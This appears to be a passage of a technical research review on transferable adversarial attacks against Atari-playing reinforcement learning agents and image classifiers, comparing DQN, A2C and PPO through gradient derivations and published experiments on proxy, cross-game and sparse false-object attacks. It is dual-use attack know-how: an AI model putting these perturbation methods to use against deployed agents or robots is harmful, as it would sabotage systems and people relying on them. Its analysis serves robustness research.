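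The usual attack loss, −log π(a*|x), does not measure how much a wrong action lowers the return. Two agents could have well-aligned gradients on screens where a wrong action does no harm and poorly aligned ones at the moments that decide points. Their average alignment would be high, but the transferred attack would barely lower the return. An alignment score that gave more weight to observations where a wrong action does more harm would probably predict the drop in return better.

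This could also make DQN agents behave differently from policy networks. If a DQN's Q-values are accurate, the decisions that are easiest to change are those between actions of similar value, where a mistake loses the least reward. A policy network can give two actions similar probabilities even when one is much worse. In the Atari experiments, though, DQN agents were more susceptible to white-box attacks than the other agents, so any such protection must have been weak.

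The states in the sum depend on the victim's earlier mistakes. After one wrong move, the victim may reach a state it rarely saw in training, where its preferences are less certain and its gradient may align differently with the source agent's. Alignment measured on screens from normal play therefore describes the first mistake better than later ones.

Tasks also differ in how mistakes accumulate. Suppose a robot falls if it takes a wrong action at any of 50 critical moments. If a same-algorithm attack has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a mistake at each moment and a cross-family attack has a 2 percent chance, the robot survives the first attack in 8 percent of episodes and the second in 36 percent. A three-point gap per decision becomes a 28-point gap per episode. If the chances were instead 40 and 20 percent, the robot would almost always fall under both attacks, and the results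 would not show the larger difference between them.

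## Does training with the same algorithm make gradients similar?

Training with the same algorithm probably makes two agents' input gradients more similar, but a search found no published measurements of gradient alignment between DQN, A2C and PPO agents. The closest measurements are of which on-screen objects agents respond to, and agents trained with the same algorithm are clearly similar in this respect. There are good mathematical reasons to expect an A2C agent and a PPO agent with matching settings to be as similar as two A2C agents. The mathematical case for a sharp difference between these agents and DQN agents is weaker. Part of the difference between DQN and policy networks also comes from how attackers build the loss rather than from training.

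### What an algorithm can change

An algorithm adjusts a network's weights, while an attack follows slopes with respect to the observation. The connection is easiest to see in a network without hidden layers, which scores an action as z = w · x. The slope of this score with respect to the weights is the observation x, and its slope with respect to the observation is w. Each step of plain gradient descent therefore adds a multiple of the current observation to the weights. After training, the input gradient of the score is

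$$\nabla_x z = w = w_0 + \sum_t c_t\, x_t.$$

Here w₀ is the random starting weights, the x_t are the observations seen in training, and c_t is how far training pushed the score up or down at each observation. The algorithm sets the rule for c_t and influences the observations by affecting how the agent plays. Two agents trained with the same algorithm share the rule but have different starting weights and different observations.

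Training can't change any part of an agent's weights that has no effect on its scores for real observations. Suppose an observation has two numbers and the second is always zero in real observations. Agents with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) then score every real observation identically, but their gradient alignment is −0.92. The second weight keeps its random starting value under every algorithm, and an attacker who can alter the second number will exploit that weight.

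Atari screens probably have many such directions, since ordinary game graphics contain no fine pixel noise. Agents with hidden layers don't follow the formula exactly, and optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's steps. Still, the example shows why two agents can learn the same game with the same algorithm and end up with poorly aligned gradients.

### How the attack weights rival actions

A DQN source and a policy source can push an observation in different directions even if they respond to it in the same way. This follows from the attack loss. With y as the softmax of the scores z, the loss −log y_{a*} equals −z_{a*} + log Σ_b e^{z_b}. Differentiating it gives the weighted sum over rival actions introduced earlier, which splits into a length and a direction:

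$$\nabla_x J = \sum_b y_b\,(\nabla_x z_b - \nabla_x z_{a^*}) = (1-y_{a^*}) \sum_{b \neq a^*} q_b\,(\nabla_x z_b - \nabla_x z_{a^*}).$$

The factor 1 − y_{a*} affects only the gradient's length, which FGSM and the ℓ2 attack discard. The direction depends on q_b = y_b/(1 − y_{a*}), which is action b's share of the total weight on actions other than a*.

For DQN sources, Huang and colleagues used a softmax temperature of 1, so they did not rescale the Q-values before applying the softmax. Q-values for different actions are often close together because one move rarely changes the expected return by much. The scores in this table are invented.

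| | DQN | Policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the three actions | 10.0, 9.9, 9.8 | 5, 2, 0 |
| Runner-up's share of the rivals' weight | 52% | 88% |
| Third action's share | 48% | 12% |
| Length factor, 1 − y_{a*} | 0.63 | 0.05 |

The attack on the DQN promotes both rivals almost equally, while the attack on the policy network mostly promotes the runner-up. If both agents have the same slopes, and the directions that promote the two rivals are perpendicular and equally steep, the gradient alignment is 0.82 instead of 1. The reduction is entirely due to the attacks weighting the rivals differently.

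Lower alignment doesn't always make the attack worse. In this example, the runner-up must gain 0.1 on the DQN's preferred action to overtake it. If the gradient of each difference in Q-values has length 1, this takes a perturbation of length 0.135 along the DQN's own gradient, but only 0.101 along the policy network's, because less of the perturbation goes toward the third action. The usual white-box attack on a DQN is therefore not always the best one, even to first order.

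The weighting also depends on arbitrary choices of scale. Dividing the Q-values by 0.05 before the softmax would raise the second-best action's share to 88 percent, and so would training the DQN on rewards 20 times as large, though neither change affects which action is best. The effect disappears when there are only two actions, because the best action then has a single rival. It also shrinks when a policy network's scores are close together, as the DQN's Q-values are.

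This mechanism is derived, but the size of its effect in real agents is unknown. It could make DQN sources more like each other than like policy networks. It gives no reason for A2C, PPO and TRPO agents to differ, so it can't explain why attacks would transfer better between agents trained with the same one of these three algorithms. Researchers could measure its effect without training new agents, by repeating a DQN-to-PPO attack at several temperatures.

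### How good the state is, and which action is better

A Q-network has to represent how good the current state is as well as which action is better, because each Q-value is the state's value plus the action's advantage. A policy network needs only the comparison between actions. If the true Q-values of three actions are 10.0, 9.9 and 9.8, a network that outputs 9.9 for all three has a mean squared error of only 0.007 but doesn't distinguish between the actions. A network that outputs 10.5, 10.4 and 10.3 ranks them correctly but has a mean squared error of 0.25. Squared error can therefore penalize errors in the state's value far more than errors in the ranking.

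The state's value has no direct effect on the attack gradient. It adds the same amount to every Q-value, so it cancels when the formula subtracts the preferred action's slope from another action's. Any effect must be indirect, through hidden layers used both to estimate the state's value and to rank the actions. It is plausible, but still a conjecture, that if DQN's hidden units mostly track features that predict the score, a perturbation that disturbs those features may also change the ranking of actions.

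The critic further weakens the contrast when it shares hidden layers with the policy, as it did in the A3C agents on Atari. Training the critic may affect those layers much less in A2C than value training does in Q-learning. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) reports that a weight of 0.5 on A2C's value loss worked well across environments, while its theory implied a weight of 100 for a Q-learning method built on the same network.

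If the state's value shapes the gradients, an A2C agent with a shared critic should have gradients more similar to a DQN agent's than an A2C agent with a separate critic does. Both A2C agents would use the same policy update on the same kind of data, so comparing them would isolate the effect of the objective better than comparing A2C with DQN.

### Replayed and fresh data

In the linear example, learning from replayed data instead of fresh play changes which observations are in the sum. Researchers have measured differences in the states that agents visit and in the objects they rely on, but the link between these differences and input gradients is conjecture.

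In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) collected agents trained with seven algorithms and largely the same network. In Seaquest, agents trained with A2C visited different states from those trained with Ape-X, an elaborate version of DQN, but much the same states as those trained with an evolutionary method, which makes random changes to the weights and doesn't use backpropagation. The A2C and evolutionary agents had settled on the same mediocre strategy. An image classifier used to identify the algorithm from game states also tended to confuse A2C with the evolutionary method.

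The states an agent visits therefore depend on the strategy it finds, and unrelated algorithms can find the same one. But similar states didn't seem to produce similar networks. Across games, agents trained by gradient methods gave more weight to the newest of the four screens than to the older ones, while agents trained by evolutionary methods did not. A2C and DQN-type agents both weight the newest screen more, which could make their gradients slightly more aligned if their slopes on that screen agree in sign.

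Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide more direct evidence that replay matters. They trained ten agents with each of A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts the distribution of returns and not just the average. All the agents had the same network architecture. For a fixed set of 50 screens per game, they traced each network's output back to the pixels and added up the contributions of each object's pixels, such as those of the ball or the paddle.

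In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Early in training, agents from all four algorithms shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle. By the end, the bricks accounted for about 60 percent of the total in DQN and QR-DQN agents, but only about 20 percent in A2C and PPO agents. Changing the colour of the bricks eliminated almost all the reward of the DQN and QR-DQN agents and barely affected the A2C and PPO agents. Changing the score display and the wall harmed none of them.

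Beylier and colleagues attribute part of this split to the replay buffer, which they say biases attention towards the bricks. The objective could also explain it, because the remaining bricks indicate how many points are still available and are therefore useful for predicting value. These explanations may both be right, but if agents trained with the Q-learning method without a buffer also relied on the bricks, the objective would be the better explanation.

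If the buffer is responsible, the algorithm itself may not determine how similar the gradients are. Beylier and colleagues list buffer size as one of the settings that can bias what an agent attends to, and they cite earlier work that linked a DQN's attention in Breakout to its memory size and network depth. Two DQN agents with very different buffers might therefore have less similar gradients than two with the same buffer.

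### Entropy bonuses and clipping

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for choosing actions randomly, which keeps the actions' scores closer together. Suppose the bonus halves the policy network's scores from 5, 2 and 0 to 2.5, 1 and 0. Their slopes also halve, but the factor 1 − y_{a*} in the attack formula rises from 0.05 to 0.23, so the gradient becomes about twice as long. Its direction also changes, because the runner-up's share of the weight on actions other than a* falls from 88 to 73 percent.

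The longer gradient doesn't make an agent easier to fool if the agent always takes its preferred action. Halving every score doesn't change which action the agent prefers for any observation, so the same perturbations still change its choice. An agent that samples actions from its probabilities would respond differently.

The bonus is also unlikely to explain a gap between A2C and PPO, since standard versions of both include it. It could contribute to a gap between either of them and DQN, which has no bonus in its loss and explores by taking some random actions.

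PPO's clipping has no such simple link to the input gradient. It slows changes to the policy but doesn't limit how confident the policy can become. If an action's probability can rise by a fifth on each batch, it can still go from 50 to 86 percent in three batches. Clipping might produce smoother networks by preventing large, harmful updates, but this is also conjecture.

### Why A2C and PPO should be close

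The link between A2C and PPO is much firmer, because it concerns the updates that produce the weights. A2C follows the gradient of log π(a|s) multiplied by the estimated advantage Â. PPO uses the ratio r between the action's new and old probabilities, and where clipping is inactive its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \big(r\hat A\big) = \hat A\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} = r\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

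At the first update on each batch, the probability ratio r is 1, so PPO's gradient equals A2C's. In later updates on the same batch, PPO multiplies each example's A2C gradient by r, or by zero where clipping applies. Given the same weights and advantage estimate, each example's PPO gradient therefore either points in the same direction as its A2C gradient or is zero.

In *A2C is a special case of PPO*, Huang and colleagues conclude that earlier comparisons of PPO and A2C in effect compared two sets of PPO settings. PPO collects longer stretches of play than A2C and reuses them. It also usually has a different optimizer and a clipped value loss. Its advantage estimates usually blend returns over many lengths of play, whereas A2C adds up at most five rewards and uses the critic to estimate the rest.

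Identical updates don't guarantee aligned gradients. The two programs in the CartPole check produced identical models because they also started from the same weights and encountered the same random events. Two A2C agents trained with different seeds may have very different gradients even though they share an update rule. The derivation does imply that, with matched settings and different seeds, attacks should transfer from A2C to PPO exactly as well as from one A2C agent to another.

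That prediction no longer follows with the usual settings. A2C-to-PPO transfer could fall anywhere between A2C-to-A2C and A2C-to-DQN transfer, depending on how much the settings change the networks. In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues' A2C and PPO agents placed similarly little weight on the bricks, which suggests that the settings mattered less there than the difference between these two algorithms and DQN.

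### Q-learning as a policy gradient

Value-based and policy-based algorithms are less distinct than their names suggest. Soft Q-learning is a version of Q-learning that adds a reward for keeping the policy random, with a temperature τ setting the reward's strength. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel show that it makes the same updates, on average, as an actor-critic method.

The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). Taking logarithms shows what a Q-value contains:

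$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \tau \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

up to a constant. Q-learning reduces the squared gap between Q and a target y, so its gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}(Q-y)^2 = \big(\nabla_\theta V + \tau\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi\big)(Q-y).$$

The part with log π makes actions more likely when they turn out better than predicted, and the part with V corrects the estimate of the state's value. When averaged over the policy's own actions, these parts are respectively the actor and critic updates of an actor-critic algorithm.

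Schulman and colleagues tested this on Atari by keeping A2C's network and data collection and changing only the update. A weight of 100 on the value loss made learning unstable for both soft Q-learning and A2C, so they rescaled the value loss to match A2C's usual setting. The resulting Q-learning method's learning curves closely matched A2C's. In a separate test, they trained DQN with five-step targets instead of one-step targets. It did better on Pong and Q*bert and worse on other games, the same pattern they saw with multi-step policy gradients.

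The equality has conditions that an ordinary DQN doesn't meet. It requires data from the agent's current policy, but DQN replays old data. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) also notes that ordinary Q-learning is the case where the temperature falls to zero. The policy then always takes the best action, so DQN has to add random moves to explore, and its actions no longer come from the policy in the equation.

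*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) partly removes the restriction on data. It shows that the relation between values and the optimal stochastic policy holds along any sequence of actions, whatever policy produced it. But the relation describes agents that have fully solved the task, and trained networks satisfy it only approximately.

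Both results concern updates to the weights or values on states that occur, not slopes with respect to pixels, but they still matter for attacks. If a Q-network and a policy network satisfy the equation for Q(s, a) at every input, dividing the Q-values by τ before the softmax gives exactly the same attack gradient as the policy network, but leaving the temperature at 1 does not. With τ = 0.01, for example, policy scores of 5, 2 and 0 correspond to a best Q-value and two others only 0.03 and 0.05 below it. The second-best action's share of the softmax weight on the actions other than the best is then 88 percent with the policy scores and about 50 percent with the undivided Q-values, although the two networks behave identically.

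A soft Q-learning agent that learns from its own recent play may therefore be closer to A2C than to DQN, even though it is usually grouped with DQN. If attacks from A2C transferred well to such an agent, researchers would classify the result as strong cross-family transfer, but the cause would be that the two agents learn in nearly the same way.

### Image classifiers trained by reward

Studies of image classifiers can change the objective while keeping the training images and the network fixed. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained some classifiers with standard supervised learning and others with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning classifiers guessed a label, received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 otherwise, and updated with a policy gradient. Half of their guesses came from the network's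 probabilities, and half were uniformly random.

The attack took up to 250 small steps along the source's gradient, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The table shows the victims' accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. "Label" means supervised training and "reward" means reinforcement learning. The bonus measures how much shared training helps the attack, and is the sum of the two accuracies with different training minus the sum of the two with the same training.

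| Source and victim networks | Label to label | Label to reward | Reward to label | Reward to reward | Bonus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-layer to 4-layer | 37.4% | 32.2% | 56.2% | 56.7% | −5.6 |
| 4-layer to 6-layer | 14.1% | 13.4% | 35.2% | 35.2% | −0.6 |
| 6-layer to 6-layer | 5.8% | 8.3% | 48.5% | 48.8% | 2.1 |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-18 | 46.1% | 66.9% | 81.1% | 75.4% | 26.5 |

Zou and colleagues emphasize that transfer was asymmetric on the 6-layer network. Attacks from the supervised classifier left the reward-trained one with 8 percent accuracy, but attacks in the other direction left the supervised one with 48 percent. The source accounts for almost all of this gap, since attacks from reward-trained classifiers were weak against both supervised and reward-trained victims.

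The first two rows are the fairest test of shared training because the source and victim are always separate networks. Neither row shows an advantage for a source trained with the victim's objective. In the other two rows, the attacks between classifiers with the same training appear to be white-box attacks on the source itself, so ResNet-18's 26.5-point advantage may come from attacking a network through its own weights. Testing with a second ResNet-18, trained with the same objective but a different seed, would show whether the objective contributed to that advantage.

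The reward-trained sources were weak because the attack made poor progress on them. From one attack step to the next, the gradients had a cosine of about 0.8 on the supervised 6-layer network but about −0.2 on the reward-trained network, so many steps on the latter partly undid the one before. This cosine doesn't measure alignment between two networks' gradients. On unperturbed images, the reward-trained network's gradients were only about 10 percent shorter on average than the supervised network's.

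The advantage of the reward-trained network also depended on the attack. When the attacker used only the signs of the gradient and could change each colour value by at most 8/255, the supervised network kept 13 percent accuracy and the reward-trained one 16 percent. Under the Euclidean attack, the supervised network kept 5 percent and the reward-trained one 56 percent. The transfer results come from the Euclidean attack, so they may not apply to FGSM.

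The two objectives are also closer than they sound. A reward-trained classifier learns from an image only when it guesses the right label, and it then makes that label more likely, just as supervised training does. With ten classes and half the guesses random, the average policy-gradient update for an image with correct label y is

$$\big(0.05 + 0.5\,\pi(y \mid x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

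This is the supervised update except for the bracket, which gives images that the network already classifies confidently and correctly up to 11 times as much weight as images it gets wrong. Sampling also adds noise. The reward-trained networks trained for 2,000 passes over the images, versus 100 for the supervised ones, and kept a constant learning rate. Any of these differences could have changed the gradients.

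The experiment shows that changing how a network is trained can make it a much weaker source of transferable attacks, even with the same data and architecture. It provides no evidence that two networks with the same objective share more weaknesses. The task ends after one guess, so the classifiers needed no critic, Q-values or replay buffer, and the results are little evidence about the differences between DQN and PPO.

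### What has been measured in trained agents

The object profiles of Beylier and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of gradients. In all four games, agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar profiles than agents trained with different algorithms. The test used to compare them ranks the distances between all pairs of agents and gives a score R, where 0 means no separation by algorithm and 1 means complete separation. R was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pacman.

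With ten agents per algorithm, this separation is very unlikely to be due to chance. The p-value was 0.01 in every game, the lowest possible with the test's 99 random regroupings. The main findings also held with three other methods of tracing outputs to pixels, including plain gradients.

Like the Atari transfer curves, R pools all pairs of agents trained with different algorithms, so it supports the claim about individual algorithms better than the claim about families. The agents do split by family on the Breakout bricks, but those are one object in one game. Beylier and colleagues also define an algorithm as the learning rule and its settings, so a difference between A2C and PPO could come from settings alone.

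Skill could explain some of the similarity between profiles. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) compared where agents and people attend on the screen, using agents trained with C51, Rainbow, DQN, A2C and two evolutionary methods. The higher an agent's score, the more its attention resembled a person's, with an average correlation of 0.63 across five games. Algorithms that reach similar scores may therefore look related. In Breakout, DQN scored about 200 while the other three reached about 400. But QR-DQN relied on the bricks as heavily as DQN did despite its higher score, so skill can't fully explain the similarity there.

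Similar profiles also don't imply aligned gradients, because a profile measures how much an object matters, not which changes to it favour which action. Suppose the ball covers two pixels, and the gradient of the loss over those pixels is (2, −1) for one agent and (−1, 2) for another. The ball matters equally to both agents, but their gradient alignment is −0.8.

The reverse can also happen, since agents whose sensitivity is spread differently across the screen may still be most sensitive to the same few pixels, which are the ones an ℓ1 attack changes. Measuring alignment directly would take little extra work once the agents are trained. Researchers could compute the attack gradients of all 40 agents on the same 50 screens and compare every pair, first on screens where both agents rank the same action highest and then on the rest. They could repeat this with the DQN scores at several temperatures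 to see how much of the gap between DQN and the policy networks comes from the attack loss.

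## How much transfer comes from the shared task rather than the shared algorithm?

Much of the transfer probably comes from things that agents have in common regardless of their algorithm, but the task may not be the most important of these. Networks that never learned to play a game have produced attacks on DQN and PPO agents that were about as strong as attacks from another agent trained with the victim's algorithm. Perturbations have also transferred between agents that play different games, which a shared task can't explain. These experiments don't vary the task and the algorithm separately, so they don't show how much each contributes.

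### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image classifiers are easy to fool because they learn patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. They call these patterns non-robust features. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let a feature f assign a number to each image. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

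$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is also robust if it stays useful when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation δ from an allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps a network predict the correct label, but a small adversarial change to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't penalize a network for relying on such features.

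Features are properties of the data, so networks trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same ones. A perturbation that reverses a feature then misleads every network that uses that feature. This explanation of transfer does not depend on the algorithm. For agents, the equivalent data would be a game's screens and rewards.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a standard network mistook it for another class, then labeled it as that class. Every label in the new dataset looks wrong to a person. Yet networks trained on it classified ordinary CIFAR-10 images with 63.3 percent accuracy when the new classes were random and 43.7 percent when they followed a fixed rule, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the new class. In a further test with five network designs, those that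 learned most from such a dataset were also fooled most often by attacks from the network used to build it.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) confirmed the experiment but narrowed its conclusion in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They got similar accuracies of 62.0 and 33.4 percent. But when they trained on perturbations designed to fool one network and not others trained from different seeds, the accuracies were 11.3 and 7.8 percent, about the same as guessing. They call such perturbations adversarial bugs because each exploits blind spots of a single network.

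Bugs were common only among small perturbations. When each colour value could change by at most 3/255, about 40 percent of successful attacks barely affected four other networks trained in the same way, compared with only 0.2 percent at 8/255. The Atari experiments used an ε of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255, so bugs could explain why white-box attacks there worked better than attacks from another agent trained with the same algorithm. They can't explain why attacks from an agent trained with a different algorithm did even worse, since bugs don't transfer even between identically trained networks.

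That second gap requires features that some training methods learn and others don't. Li, Wang and colleagues found such features in images (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, 2023). They extracted the non-robust features that a supervised classifier had learned from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and trained other networks on those features alone. Supervised networks kept 64.5 percent of their usual accuracy. Networks trained with contrastive learning, which uses no labels, kept 7.4 percent, and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, kept 14.1 percent.

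Attacks transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when both networks were ResNet-50s. This resembles an algorithm effect, because the images stay the same and only the learning method changes. But contrastive and supervised learning have less in common than DQN and PPO, which both learn to earn the same reward. Attacks from supervised classifiers did transfer to classifiers trained with rewards, which is a smaller change of objective. Zou and colleagues conclude that training with rewards leaves a classifier's weak regions in place and mainly makes them harder to find by following gradients.

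### Attacks from networks that never played

If shared features cause transfer, the source of an attack doesn't have to be a reinforcement learning agent. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li studied an attacker who can't play the game and can only eavesdrop on the victim. The attacker trains a substitute network, called a proxy, on the overheard data by ordinary prediction. The last column compares the proxy's attacks with those from a separate agent trained with the victim's algorithm.

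| Proxy | What the attacker sees | What the proxy predicts | Strength of its attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychic | Screens | The next screen | Generally weaker, but similar in Breakout |
| Assessor | Screens and rewards | The return | Generally needs a larger ε |
| Imitator | Screens and actions | The victim's action | Comparable in all four games |

The victims were noise-trained DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. The attacks perturbed every screen, mostly with a single gradient step, at five sizes under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits. The paper's Pong examples use perturbations of size 0.03 under the ℓ∞ limit and 2.4 under the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ∞ size is 30 times the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues tested.

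The imitator had a different network layout from the victims and learned by classification, yet its attacks worked about as well as same-algorithm transfer. The psychic doesn't even output actions. Inkawhich and colleagues explain these results by similar input gradients. Their ideal proxy M for a victim T would minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert \nabla_x J_M(x_i) - c\,\nabla_x J_T(x_i)\big\rVert,$$

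where the constant c allows the two gradients to differ in length. They describe this as a theoretical goal that nobody could optimize directly. On a single screen, with the best choice of c, the distance is the length of the proxy's gradient times the sine of the angle between the two gradients. It therefore shrinks as the gradients align, but also when the proxy's gradient merely gets shorter. Gradient alignment avoids that problem, but the paper reports no measurements of it. Its evidence is visual. Under the ℓ2 limit, for example, perturbations from the imitator and the assessor looked much like those from the agent trained with the victim's algorithm.

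Inkawhich and colleagues hypothesize that a proxy only has to learn a task related to the victim's, because it will then use the screen in a similar way. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the task, because every proxy learned from screens the victim had visited, while the comparison agent learned from its own play. The imitator also copied the victim's choices. This copying may have made up for not knowing the victim's algorithm, so the algorithm may still matter. A better test would be to train the imitator on an A2C agent's play and use it to attack a DQN agent.

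The study also lacks a proxy trained on an unrelated task. Even a network with random weights would respond to the edges of objects, and perturbations computed from it might hurt an agent that tolerates uniform noise.

The assessor could also help test whether DQN agents differ from PPO agents because DQN agents must estimate how good a state is. The assessor learns only to make that estimate, so if this explanation is right, its attacks should work relatively better against DQN. Comparing them with the imitator's attacks on the same victims would keep one victim's general fragility from skewing the result.

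The comparison agent had one advantage from learning by play: it knew when to attack. The proxies had seen only one way of playing and could not tell which moments mattered. Inkawhich and colleagues worked around this by predicting the next screen for each possible action and using the assessor to estimate the value of each predicted screen. Attacks timed this way did better than attacks at random moments but worse than attacks timed by the comparison agent.

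### Perturbations from a different game

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested transfer between games. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task, here a game.) The attack takes one random screen from the source agent's game and finds a small perturbation that changes that agent's action. It then scales the perturbation to a fixed Euclidean length and adds it to every screen the victim sees.

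In one experiment, the source agents were trained normally and the victims were trained to resist perturbations. A pattern from a CrazyClimber agent had an impact of 54.6 percent in RoadRunner and 65.9 percent in Pong. Gaussian noise of the same length had almost no impact.

| Victim's game | Gaussian noise | Pattern from the same game | Pattern from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 2.3% | 39.7% | 54.6% |
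| Pong | 1.9% | 100% | 65.9% |
| BankHeist | 6.1% | 75.8% | 24.1% |

Korkmaz calculates these figures by dividing the lost score by the gap between the clean score and the score from always choosing the worst action, so they are not return drops. If those two scores in Pong are 21 and −21, an impact of 65.9 percent lowers the agent's score from 21 to about −7, a return drop of 132 percent.

All the agents were variants of DQN. The sources used double DQN, which corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values, and the victims used double DQN with added training against perturbations. The attack therefore transferred across games and training methods, but only between value-based agents. Korkmaz concludes that the shared weaknesses don't depend on the training algorithm, but the experiments support this only for variants of DQN.

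The RoadRunner result is hard to explain by the shared task, because the pattern from CrazyClimber did more damage than one from RoadRunner itself. Visual similarity doesn't explain it either. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz's summary of the work, reports no correlation between how similar two games looked and how much damage an attack did when moved between them. The cause could be the network layout and screen format that the agents share. DQN training might also leave the same weakness in every agent, whatever the game, which would be an algorithm effect. Without a PPO or A2C agent, the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

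Transfer between games also depended on how the attacker computed the perturbation. Korkmaz compared two methods on ordinarily trained double DQN agents. The Carlini-Wagner method searches for a perturbation with a small Euclidean length. The elastic-net method also penalizes the sum of the absolute changes, which concentrates the perturbation on fewer pixels.

| Victim's game | Gaussian noise | Carlini-Wagner, from another game | Elastic-net, from another game |
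|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 7.8% | 2.2% | 49.6% |
| RoadRunner | 2.7% | 91.9% | 81.6% |
| JamesBond | 3.8% | 30.4% | 91.0% |
| CrazyClimber | 5.4% | 3.6% | 99.3% |
| TimePilot | 3.1% | 1.7% | 31.2% |
| Pong | 4.5% | 96.6% | 94.6% |

In three of the six games, Carlini-Wagner patterns from another game did no better than noise. Elastic-net patterns beat noise in all six.

A pattern that stays on the screen can make an agent play worse without changing any feature that predicts good play. If a linear agent scores each action a as w_a · x, where x is the screen, adding a pattern v changes that score by w_a · v on every screen. The agent then tends to choose whichever action gains most. Something similar happened in CrazyClimber, where 70.8 percent of the changed actions switched to the same action and the agent got stuck in one place.

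Korkmaz takes such consistent shifts as evidence of non-robust features. But the linear agent would show the same shift whether or not v predicted anything. A relabelling test like that of Ilyas and colleagues would be more convincing. Researchers could train a network on perturbed screens, each labelled with the action the perturbation caused, then test whether it plays sensibly on clean screens.

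Robot policies also seem to share weaknesses across tasks. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) studied policies that act on camera images and written instructions. An attack on both cameras left one policy with a success rate of 22.2 percent on its tasks. Adding a defence learned on a different set of tasks raised this to 87.2 percent. The defence was an update to a policy's weights, which suggests that the policies started from a common network. The shared weakness may therefore come from that network and not from similar tasks.

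### A ball that isn't there

A feature shared by all agents could explain why Huang and colleagues' ℓ1 attacks worked almost as well across algorithms as on the victim itself. An attacker can alter what the picture shows by changing a few pixels enough.

Whether a feature is robust depends on which perturbations the attacker may use. Suppose an agent finds the ball in Pong by adding up the brightness of two pixels, each of which rises from 0 to 1 when the ball is there. At ε = 0.001, an ℓ∞ attack can raise this sum by only 0.002. The ℓ1 attack has a total budget of about 28 and needs only 8 to draw a false ball on all four screens. So the ball's position is a robust feature under the ℓ∞ limit but not under the ℓ1 limit. Since every good Pong agent follows the ball, a false ball should mislead all of them.

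Non-robust features can be meaningful to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small but informative parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose. A ball two pixels wide would be another example.

If this explanation is right, some ℓ1 attacks should also fail to transfer between algorithms. In Breakout, a false ball should fool all four kinds of agent that Beylier and colleagues studied, but false bricks should mainly fool the DQN and QR-DQN agents, which relied on the bricks far more than the other two did.

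Korkmaz's elastic-net results give some indirect support, since the sparser patterns transferred between games more reliably. An attack computed on a CrazyClimber agent isn't designed to draw a Pong ball, but a Pong agent might mistake any small bright spot for one. The floor on returns could also explain the ℓ1 results. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could draw false balls by hand, without a source agent, and show them rarely enough to keep returns above the floor. If these did as much harm to DQN, TRPO and A3C agents as equally rare ℓ1 attacks, the source agent's training algorithm would not matter.

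### Varying the task and the algorithm separately

The earlier model of transfer can include the task as well as the family:

$$T_{ij} = \mu + s_i + v_j + \beta F_{ij} + \tau G_{ij} + e_{ij},$$

where G is 1 if source and victim learned the same game and 0 otherwise. In an experiment on a single game, G is always 1, so τ can't be separated from the overall level μ. High transfer between DQN and PPO agents in Pong could then come from Pong, from the network layout or from the way Atari agents receive their screens.

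Separating these requires four kinds of pair, for which the accounts make different predictions.

| Source and victim | Only the task matters | Only the algorithm matters | The task sets a floor and the algorithm adds to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game, same algorithm | High | High | Highest |
| Same game, different algorithm | High | Low | Medium |
| Different game, same algorithm | Low | High | Low or medium |
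| Different game, different algorithm | Low | Low | Lowest |

Huang and colleagues' results cover the first two rows. Transfer was weaker between algorithms than within the same one, but still substantial in most games, so neither the task nor the exact algorithm can be all that matters. Both findings fit a baseline level of transfer that doesn't depend on the algorithm, plus an additional amount when the algorithm is the same. But Korkmaz found high transfer between games, which suggests that part of the baseline doesn't depend on the particular game either.

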